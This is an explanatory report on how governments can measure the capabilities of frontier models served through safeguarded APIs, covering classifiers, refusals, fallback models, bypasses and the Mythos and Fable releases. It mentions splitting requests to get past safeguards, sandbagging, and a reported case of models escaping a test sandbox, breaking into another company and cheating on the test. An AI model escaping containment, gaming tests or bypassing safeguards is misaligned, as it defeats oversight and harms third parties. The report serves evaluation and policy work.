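# What governments can learn about frontier AI models served through safeguarded commercial APIs

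## Hosted models, their safeguards and the governments that test them

The most capable AI models, called frontier models, mostly run on computers that their developers or large cloud companies control. A customer's software sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back, but the customer never receives the model's weights, the learned numbers that training produces. A model served this way is a hosted model, and the channel that carries the requests is an application programming interface (API).

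Claude Mythos Preview, which the American developer Anthropic announced in April 2026, is an example of this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), approved organisations could use the model through Anthropic's own API or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Once their free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received (a token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word). Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced its own version the same day in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Access to it was limited to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for a chosen group of companies and software maintainers.

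### One request, there and back

Suppose a security engineer at a bank gives a hosted model some of the bank's own code and asks it to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. The company that runs the service first checks who holds the account and whether the terms of use allow this kind of work. Rate limits cap how many requests the account can send and how much text it can exchange in a given period. An input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, screens the request and can block it if it looks dangerous. If the request gets through, the main model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to decline certain tasks. An output classifier screens the model's answer and can stop it before it reaches the engineer. Some services also have a fallback, a weaker model that answers flagged requests in place of the one the customer chose.

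Not every service has all of these layers, and their order varies. The layers and the monitoring of accounts over time make up the model's safeguards, and their settings can differ between customers. In October 2026 Anthropic opened three tiers of access, with what it calls "reduced blocking classifiers", for security professionals who pass its checks. Two engineers can therefore send the same prompt to a model with the same weights and get different results.

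Users can sometimes get past safeguards by wording or arranging their requests differently, which is called a bypass or jailbreak. The engineer's request, for instance, might succeed if it were split into small, innocent-looking pieces. In June 2026, US officials barred Anthropic from serving two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreigners after learning of a reported bypass that worked on both. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not verify nationality inside shared cloud infrastructure. The company objected that the bypass was narrow and had unlocked one cybersecurity capability in one instance. The US government had lifted the ban by early July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere forzar a las tecnológicas a seguir sus reglas* (2026).

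A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model the way it can a hosted one, because anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and run the model privately. A government laboratory can test such a model without permission, repeat a test thousands of times without meeting a rate limit, and train the refusals away, all without the developer learning what it asked. It also avoids the commercial service's classifiers, which run on the company's servers and are not part of the download. With a hosted model, the laboratory has these freedoms only if the developer grants them, voluntarily or because a law requires it.

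### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Governments test frontier models mainly to find out whether the models could help someone cause severe harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, lists the usual subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and work done without human direction, such as AI research. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test in one of these areas.

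The easiest test to picture is what security specialists call capture the flag. The testers set up a computer with a weakness in it and hide a short string of text, the flag, where an intruder would have to break in to read it. They give the model a command line and tell it to find the flag. The model inspects the system, attacks a possible weakness, reads the error message and tries something else. It passes if it returns the right string, so nobody has to judge the quality of its writing. Testers run each task several times and report the average, because a model that succeeds once may fail the next time.

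Biology and chemistry are harder to score so neatly. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts tried to write a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet. But when 153 people attempted multistage work in a laboratory, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many completed it. Testing whether people can write a protocol doesn't test whether they can produce a virus. Cheaper tests use only questions. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre, measures how much a model helps with work that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*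 reported that Scale tested about 30 models and that the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly.

When requests pass through a safeguarded commercial API, all of these tests measure the safeguards as well as the model. A classifier that detects an attempt to break into a computer cannot reliably distinguish a dummy computer from a real one. It may block the attempt, and the model then scores zero on a task it might have solved in minutes. The Frontier Model Forum's list of good practices includes checking whether a low score comes from limited ability, refusal, or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging).

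### Who does the testing

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the government. It began under President Biden as the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

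By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the May agreements use the older name. The change fits an executive order, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre has few resources for its task. In November the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that it was allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A developer may therefore give the US government generous access without the public or an allied government learning anything from the result.

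The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023 with progressively harder tests. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that this record is valuable because it lets the institute compare a new model with earlier ones on the same basis.

The European Union's AI Office is mainly a regulator, the department of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able, through the Office, to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). By November the Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further information about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

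A government that wants to know what a hosted model can do is in one of three positions. It may have an agreement with the developer, as CAISI and UK AISI have had. The developer then typically gives it early access, often to a version with some safeguards reduced or removed, but the arrangement lasts only as long as both sides want it. It may have legal powers but no agreement, in which case it can make demands but has to know what to demand and be ready for a dispute. Or it may have only a customer account, in which case it pays the listed price, accepts the terms of use, and is subject to the same classifiers as every other customer.

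These positions depend more on the model and developer than on the country. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that only the British institute had by then tested Mythos directly. Because Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale, a government outside the chosen group could not use an ordinary customer account instead.

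### Mythos Preview and the alarm of April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix their systems before similarly capable models became widespread. A primary reason for the restricted release was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete, working attacks, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

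The evidence for that ability came from Anthropic's own security researchers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model a program's source code in an isolated environment, with a one-paragraph prompt that amounted to asking it to find a security flaw. It found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in OpenBSD, a system famous for its security, for 27 years. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000 in total. The researchers also asked models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack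 in the evening and had one the next morning.

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of the largest American banks on the day of the announcement to make sure they knew of the risk. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting that Friday, and the Bank of England planned one. None of these institutions could have checked Anthropic's claims by buying access to the model. Anthropic could not publish most of the proof either, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and offered cryptographic fingerprints of documents they promised to release later.

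The best early check from outside the company came from Britain's AI Security Institute. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. The model was also the first to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

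Sceptics thought the alarm excessive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is evidence against Mythos being unique, but it does little to show that its cyber ability wasn't real, and a government could reasonably find two such models more worrying than one. In a later post, the AI Security Institute reported that both models had substantially exceeded its earlier estimates of how fast cyber ability was growing.

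The episode showed governments without access how dependent they were. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported in May that the Commission had been trying for weeks to get access to Mythos. The Commission's spokesman warned that it would ensure access "if needed" once the AI Office's powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. In June Anthropic authorised access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but a month later the two sides were still negotiating the test conditions. In July the Commission accepted that security could justify restricted access, complained that companies seldom explained their criteria, and announced plans for common access rules and its own testing mechanism in 2027, ABC Color reported. ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after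 selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The US government, which already had its agreements, added a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models, which the White House finalised by early August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026).

Anthropic and governments both had serious reasons for what they wanted, Anthropic to keep Mythos Preview from most of the world and governments to examine it themselves. The same conflict will arise with any hosted model whose abilities are dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. It raises the questions of how much a government can learn about such a model from only the answers a customer receives, and what else it may fairly ask the developer to show it.

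## What it means to say that a hosted model can do something

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined an AI system's capabilities as the tasks it can perform and how competently it performs them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept the definition almost unchanged but added "in specific conditions". A statement about what a hosted model can do means very little unless it specifies those conditions. The two that matter most are how much work somebody has put into getting the model to perform well and which safeguards were running at the time.

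### Effort and safeguards

That work is called elicitation. It includes better prompts, repeated attempts, more computing time for each answer, and fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. It also includes building a harness (or scaffold), the software around a model that lets it run programs, keep notes and check its results. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on 89 command-line tasks in which the same model's pass rate ranged from about 20% to about 80% depending on the harness. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a collection of hacking tasks, rose with the amount spent on each task, because longer runs gave models more chances to recover. On a collection of defensive tasks, however, more expensive runs did not necessarily do better.

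Capability can be treated as a function of two inputs, the user's elicitation E and the service's safeguards S. For a fixed set of tasks, let C(E, S) be the model's average chance of completing one of them. We use a chance because results vary between attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as feasible for a model only if the chance of success, within a given computing budget, reaches a chosen threshold, so lucky guesses don't count. Someone who claims that "this model can write exploits" hasn't specified E or S, and C is undefined without both.

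A hosted model's underlying capability is what it can do with the safeguards off and the best elicitation anyone has managed. Its available capability is what a paying customer can get from it with ordinary effort and the safeguards on. Its reachable capability is what a determined attacker can get from it with the safeguards on, including through bypasses and whatever tools they can build or buy.

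Reachable capability normally lies between the other two. But it can exceed a published figure for underlying capability if an attacker builds a better harness than the testers had. Riegler and colleagues therefore call a developer's own measurement a lower bound, and at least one developer agrees. Its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best scaffolds available, and still describes the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

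Marginal capability is the difference a model makes to a particular actor's chance of success, given everything else the actor has. CSIS pictures the actor on a ladder with some rungs, such as money, expertise, materials and staff, already in place. A model can supply some of the missing rungs. Marginal capability therefore varies between users. Good laboratory advice may leave a novice far short of a weapon but give a well-equipped laboratory the last thing it needed.

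### What a model does unasked

All these quantities apply to tasks that somebody wants done. A propensity is what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The break-in demonstrated a capability, and because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, it was also evidence of a propensity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends assessing both, because propensities affect how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm.

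Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference mathematically. For capabilities they use a standard formula from the theory of examinations:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here exp is the exponential function, θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the chance of success changes around that difficulty. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty. More ability always raises it, but more of a propensity, such as risk-taking, can lower it. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, and a model can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless. They therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only between the two extremes.

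Romero-Alvarado and colleagues warn that tests of propensity often confuse it with ability or with refusal. They used easy questions so that wrong answers would seldom be due to a lack of ability. A capability test should instead remove anything that would make the model perform below its ability. Refusal is hard to classify because it is a trained tendency, and so a propensity, but it also works as a safeguard. For a government's purposes it belongs under S, so "safeguards off" means using a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

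### A hundred invented attack tasks

Suppose testers assemble 100 attack tasks. With safeguards off and good elicitation, the model solves 60. An ordinary customer of the commercial service gets it to solve 5, and a determined attacker gets it to solve 25. The best model that is already public solves 20.

Four officials can give a minister different but correct answers about how many tasks a new model can do. The official who protects AI companies from espionage answers 60, the number a thief could do with a stolen copy that has no safeguards. The purchasing official answers 5, the number the service did on an ordinary account. The regulator answers 25, the number that hired, skilled attackers got the service to do. The trade official answers 13, because the public model can already do 12 of those 25.

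If the trade official had subtracted 20 from 25, the answer would have been 5, which is right only if the attackers' 25 tasks include all 20 that the public model solves. If the lists have nothing in common, the new model adds all 25. An official who has only the totals can say only that the gain is between 5 and 25. Subtraction makes even less sense for the ordinary customer, because 5 minus 20 is −15 and nobody loses an ability when a second, heavily filtered model comes on the market.

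Even with the lists, the comparison is valid only if both models were tested with equal effort. If the attackers spent a month on the new model while somebody else spent an afternoon on the public one, part of the 13 comes from the extra work. An attacker can also use both models together. The Frontier Model Forum points out that one model may be good at ideas and another at carrying them out, so that together they complete a step that neither could complete alone. In that case the gain could exceed 25. If the 100 tasks are a sample of a much larger class of attacks, the 25 and the 20 each have a sampling error of about eight tasks either way, so the difference of five between them is weak evidence that the new model has a higher success rate.

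### Which number a decision needs

A cybersecurity agency deciding what hospitals and power companies must fix this month needs to know what attackers can do with all the models they can access. In the example, attackers can do 33 tasks, 20 with the public model and 13 more with the new one. For next year's defences, 60 may be the better guide, because other models catch up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that scientists broadly expect cyber-offence abilities at the level of Mythos to spread, in some cases through open models with ineffective safeguards, and to cause disruption within months.

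The right figure for judging a release depends on what the developer is releasing. If it publishes the weights, the underlying 60 applies. If it sells access through an API, the regulator needs the attacker's 25, and also the 13 to see how much difference the release makes. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They argue that a model with dangerous abilities and strong refusals may be safe to offer through an API with suitable restrictions, but that its developer should not give outsiders the weights and needs highly reliable safeguards before letting customers fine-tune the model. Applying that rule requires results from both before and after the safeguards are added.

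Any figure for what attackers can do with a model must also specify which attackers it covers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to be at least as good at eliciting a model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it. Testers can therefore stop at common bypasses and easily available tools if they are estimating what amateurs could do, but they must go further for a criminal organisation.

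For the harm that stolen weights could do, the relevant figure is the model's underlying capability when used by someone with a thief's skills and budget. The Commission's chapter describes one such group in its definition of non-state threats to a developer's security, as the equivalent of about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. People able to steal a frontier model are unlikely to be deterred by having to write a harness for it.

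A ministry that buys the service to find flaws in its own software needs to know the available capability, measured on its own work and under its own account settings. A low score is bad for the ministry, because the classifiers that hinder attackers may also hinder its engineers. The ministry also has reason to care about the model's propensities, such as a tendency to invent facts.

Assessing an export restriction requires comparing what attackers and honest customers lose. Foreign attackers lose, at most, the marginal capability they would gain over models they can get elsewhere, while honest foreign customers lose available capability. The dispute between Anthropic and the US government over Fable 5 was partly about marginal capability. Anthropic later proposed a severity scale for bypasses which, as Riegler and colleagues describe it, gives a score of zero when a publicly available tool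 produces an equivalent result in a reasonable time.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Some abilities appear only after fine-tuning. CSIS describes researchers who used specially fine-tuned models to design viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 of the designs and got 16 working viruses, though the work also required experts and a laboratory. Such an ability counts towards a hosted model's underlying capability, because the developer's staff or someone who stole the model could do the fine-tuning. It counts towards reachable capability only if customers can fine-tune the model through the service. Bowen and colleagues warn that attackers can readily get around the moderation on such services.

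The amount of training allowed in a test needs a limit, because enough training turns any model into a different one. The Commission's guidance of July 2025, which Riegler and colleagues cite, treats someone who modifies a model as a provider in their own right once the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Few attackers could use nearly that much, so a tester does better to state a training budget that fits the attacker in question.

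Costly tools raise a similar problem, because much of the ability may lie in the tools. Riegler and colleagues built a pipeline around a model small enough for a laptop, and it found all nine flaws they had planted in a test program. The perfect score means little because they had tuned the pipeline against those same flaws. But when they removed the hand-made components, the model could not trigger any of the nine, which shows that the ability lay in those components. They also cite an automated search for better harnesses that found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser but needed 192 graphics processors for seven days. A state can afford that, but a lone criminal probably can't. Any statement of reachable capability therefore has to specify the kind of attacker and list the tools.

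If a developer has never tried to elicit an ability, C still has a value, but nobody knows what it is. A zero would be a guess, so the accurate entry in a report is "untested". *The Singapore Consensus* of 2025 gives the example of a system that consistently supplied bomb-building instructions to users who asked in Morse code, a flaw that was discovered only after release. Even careful results go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time, since better prompts and tools can bring out abilities months after launch that nobody could elicit at first.

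Trusted customers may get abilities that others don't, as in Anthropic's three tiers for security professionals. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues for such arrangements as a way to give defenders an advantage. Available capability then has a separate value for each class of customer. If vetted firms in the invented example got 45 tasks solved while the public got 5, an official who quoted either figure alone would mislead the minister. The attacker's score of 25 would also need retesting, because an attacker could now impersonate a vetted firm or break into its account.

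### The objection that nobody meets the bare model

The capability of the bare model matters, as well as the capability available to customers, because safeguards work only while every route to the model runs through them. A developer might argue that only available capability matters, since customers use a service that solves 5 tasks in 100 for them, and an ability that stays behind the safeguards harms nobody. The developer is right that a purchasing official needs only the lower figure, and a company that has spent heavily on safeguards can fairly complain if a newspaper reports only that the bare model solves 60.

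Theft is the clearest exception. A thief who copies the weights is as free of the safeguards as someone who downloads an open-weight model, so the relevant figure is then 60 or more. The likelihood of theft is a separate question, and the thief would still need expensive hardware to run a frontier model. The possibility of theft is therefore a strong reason for a government to learn the model's underlying capability before deciding how well the weights must be guarded, but a much weaker reason to judge the public service by that capability.

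Bypasses answer the objection more directly, since attackers use them on the same service that everyone else buys. They justify replacing 5 with 25, but not with 60. A bypass can also make the answers it extracts worse. Riegler and colleagues cite research in which accuracy on reasoning tasks fell by as much as 92% in jailbroken answers.

The Commission's chapter lists disgruntled employees, infiltrators and even the models themselves as possible insider threats. Some staff do use models with few or no safeguards. But there are not many of them, and the developer can vet them and log what they do, so this risk is more a matter of its internal security than of its decision to sell access. Still, the break-in at Hugging Face, an outside company, began in an internal test.

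Finally, the developer can relax the safeguards, perhaps for a good reason such as customer complaints about blocked work. Available capability can then rise from 5 to 30 overnight without any change to the weights. A government may not always need to know the underlying figure, because it could instead ask for notice of each change and test again. But if it knows the figure, it can estimate in advance how much a change might let through. If it knows only what customers get today, it has to learn of the change and wait for it to happen before it can measure the effect.

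## How refusals, filters and substituted answers hide ability

When a safeguard intervenes, the customer may get a refusal, a partial answer, an answer from a different model, or an answer that the service has deliberately made worse. Each distorts a test differently, so testers can correct the score only if they know which one occurred.

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented example because its developer, Anthropic, also offered the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, under the name Mythos 5. Anthropic launched both on 9 June 2026 at the same price. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but Mythos 5 was available only to approved members of Project Glasswing. Because the two had the same weights, a difference between their scores on the same test comes mainly from the safeguards.

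### One model, two products

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, describes a two-stage cyber safeguard. A probe, a small detector that reads internal signals while the model processes a request, screened all traffic. It passed anything suspicious to a separate classifier model, and the two results together determined whether the conversation was blocked. Other classifiers covered biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training a competing model on an existing model's answers.

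The handling of a flagged request depended on how the customer reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered the request and the user saw a notice. The API that most developers use refused by default and gave a reason, but customers could choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead. In some other interfaces, the fallback was automatic and customers couldn't turn it off.

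Anthropic gave its reasons in the launch announcement. The model could make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper, and defenders and attackers often ask the same questions. In biology, the company worried about well-resourced groups, and it chose to divert most biology and chemistry requests until it could narrow the restriction. It had also found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities, and a copy might reach the public without safeguards. It preferred fallback to refusal because customers would rather have an answer from Opus 4.8 than none. It admitted that the classifiers would catch harmless requests and said it accepted this to release the model sooner.

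### Refusals that look like failures

The simplest mistake is to count a refusal as a wrong answer, and common testing software makes this easy to do. Britain's AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, a program for testing models. When a classifier declines a request, Inspect by default carries on and scores the task, typically at zero. The *Fallbacks* page of Inspect's manual calls that zero "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Testers can switch on an option that reports each refusal as an error, but they have to know they need it.

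The way testers count refusals can change a model's score greatly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported the results when the testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18%, the second best of any model. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56% and Fable 5 ranked 94th. On the company's overall index, where classifiers seldom intervened, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

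Together, the two GPQA scores put a lower bound on Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered, though neither score measures its knowledge of science. Fable 5 answered 55.56% of all the questions correctly, and Opus 4.8 supplied the other 37.62 points of the combined score. The classifiers must therefore have diverted at least 37.62% of the questions, which left at most 62.38% for Fable 5. It got at least 89% of those right.

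The model itself can also refuse a request. Anthropic warns developers in its guide to fallback and billing that the API reports both the model's own refusals and blocks by a classifier as "refusal". A category label such as "cyber" or "bio" identifies the classifier responsible, though the label can be blank. The difference matters to a tester who hopes to get a better result by having the classifiers turned off, because the model's own refusals would remain.

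Some refusals have nothing to do with dangerous subjects. One classifier reacts to requests for the model's private reasoning. One of the usual causes listed in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* is a prompt that gives the model a scratchpad to fill in before it answers. Testers have used such prompts for years because they improve results. A model could therefore lose marks on a harmless mathematics test because of the prompt's layout. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the tester has to rewrite the prompt.

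### Answers from the weaker model

Fallback removes many false zeros, but the tester may then credit one model with another's work. Anthropic's own cyber tests show how completely this can hide an ability. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs in web pages, and divides each attack into 16 measurable steps. Mythos 5 completed an average of 10.75 steps and Opus 4.8 completed 5.56. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 was nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and published no separate cyber scores for it.

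A customer who ran ExploitBench on Fable 5 with fallback would therefore have measured Opus 4.8 accurately but learned almost nothing about Fable 5. In Anthropic's launch tests, Fable 5 made no progress on cyber tasks when fallback was off and the service blocked flagged requests outright. The same weights could score close to zero, about as well as Opus 4.8, or nearly twice as well, depending on how the service handled flagged requests.

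When only some tasks fall back to another model, the error is easier to miss because the score still looks plausible. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, led Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points, but a customer using Fable 5 would have seen a lead of only 1.6. Some of the gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 may be chance, since scores vary between runs.

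Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is useful to a company deciding whether to buy the service, but it is a poor guide to how often they would trigger in a cyber test, because most of the sessions had nothing to do with hacking. Suppose 200 of 10,000 sessions involve hacking, and the safeguards trigger in all 200 and in 250 of the others. The average rate is 4.5%, but the rate for hacking is 100%. The rates that testers recorded depended heavily on the subject.

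| Work given to Fable 5 | Share refused or diverted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| All customer sessions | under 5% | Anthropic |
| Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | about 8% of tasks | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 9% of questions | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% of trials | Anthropic |
| Agents' Last Exam (long computer tasks) | about 35% of tasks | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
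| Vals AI's biology and cyber questions | nearly 100% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| ExploitBench | 99.3% of attempts | Anthropic |

The units in the table also differ. A long trial contains many requests, and any of them can trigger a classifier, so a low trigger rate per request can still produce a high rate per task.

### What a score of 44 can mean

Suppose a tester gives 100 tasks to a service that sends some requests to a weaker model, and the service solves 44. The log shows that 40 tasks went to the weaker model, which solved 8 of them. The tested model therefore solved 44 − 8 = 36 of the 60 tasks it handled. Nobody knows how it would have done on the other 40, so its true score could be anywhere from 36, if it would have failed them all, to 76, if it would have solved them all.

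The same reasoning works for any test. Let T be the number of tasks solved in total, R the number rerouted, and W the number that the weaker model solved. Then

T − W ≤ true score ≤ T − W + R

The width of the range is R, the number of rerouted tasks. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, so the range covers almost every possible score.

How far a log narrows the range depends on what it records. A tester with only the total of 44 can't rule out any score from 0 to 100, because the weaker model might have answered every task. If the tester also knows that the service rerouted 40 tasks, but not how those turned out, the true score is between 4 and 84, because the weaker model could have solved anywhere from none to all 40. Only a log that gives the model and the result for each task narrows the range to 36–76.

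Replacing the range with a single number requires an assumption about the rerouted tasks. Reporting 44 counts the substitute's successes as the tested model's, and reporting 36 counts every rerouted task as a failure. A more careful tester might divide 36 by 60 and report 60%, but this estimates the score on the whole test only if the rerouted tasks resemble the others. They probably don't, because the classifier selected them for looking dangerous. The tester could also raise the bottom of the range to 44 by assuming that the tested model, which is stronger, would have solved every task its substitute did. That is often reasonable, but a stronger model sometimes fails where a weaker one succeeds.

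*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the pass rate on Agents' Last Exam was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The 5.2-point gap doesn't measure how much the diversion lowered performance, because the two groups contained different tasks and the diverted ones may have been harder for any model. If the combined pass rate of 22.0% is the weighted average of the two groups, about 15% of the tasks were diverted, but the article says Fable 5 refused 35%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diversions differently.

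### Answers that two models wrote

Even a complete log can leave it unclear which model solved a task, because a classifier can trigger a switch to a weaker model partway through. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says that a flagged prompt never reached Fable 5, but Anthropic's system card contradicts this for cyber requests. The cyber probe reads signals inside the model, so the model must already be working on the request. On ExploitBench, the safeguards intervened after an average of 27 turns, where a turn is one exchange between the model and the test software. By then, the stronger model might have found the weakness, and the weaker one might only have finished the attack.

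How much of that work is kept depends partly on whether the customer's software receives the answer piece by piece as the model writes it or waits for the whole answer. If it receives the answer in pieces, the fallback model continues from the text already written, according to Anthropic. If it waits, the service drops the unfinished text and the fallback model starts again. The same task could therefore succeed or fail depending on this setting.

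After a conversation has fallen back to a weaker model, the service may send later requests straight to that model for about an hour, so that the customer doesn't pay for attempts the classifier would probably stop again. Those later requests carry no refusal marker because they aren't refused, so a tester who counts only refusals will undercount the responses that came from the weaker model. Each response is still labeled with the model that wrote it.

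A careful customer could therefore find Anthropic's fallback, but had to search for it. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer. The logs may not always give the reason for a switch. According to UK AISI, the API doesn't report which classifier flagged the request once a fallback model has answered, whereas Anthropic's documentation shows the category in the record. One of the two pages may be out of date, so it is worth checking before starting a long test run.

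### The safeguard that users could not see

At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards gave no visible sign when it was applied. It covered requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building the software that trains them or designing the chips they run on. Accounts of this safeguard differ, partly because Anthropic soon replaced it and rewrote the system card. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, copied out the card's original passage, which states that the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation were visible and only the one for AI development was not.

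Fable 5 answered these requests, but worse than it could have, instead of refusing them or passing them to Opus 4.8. According to the original card, the service could do this by altering the user's prompt, adding "steering vectors" (numbers that push the model's internal signals in a chosen direction), or applying a small amount of extra training to the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

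Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that critics included open-source developers, safety experts and former Anthropic employees, and that one critic called the policy "secret sabotage". By 10 June Anthropic had told her that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." In a notice that Willison quoted the next day, Anthropic said that from that week flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The system card lists the replacement among its changes for 11 June. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the service after this change when it says that requests about AI engineering are refused or rerouted like the others.

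Anthropic had a serious reason for hiding the safeguard. It explained in its notice that people can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. A hidden safeguard can be aimed more narrowly, which let the company launch quickly with few false positives. When Anthropic dropped the hidden version, it warned that users might see more of them. Attackers who can tell when a safeguard has triggered can keep adjusting a request until it gets through, but honest testers need the same information to interpret their scores.

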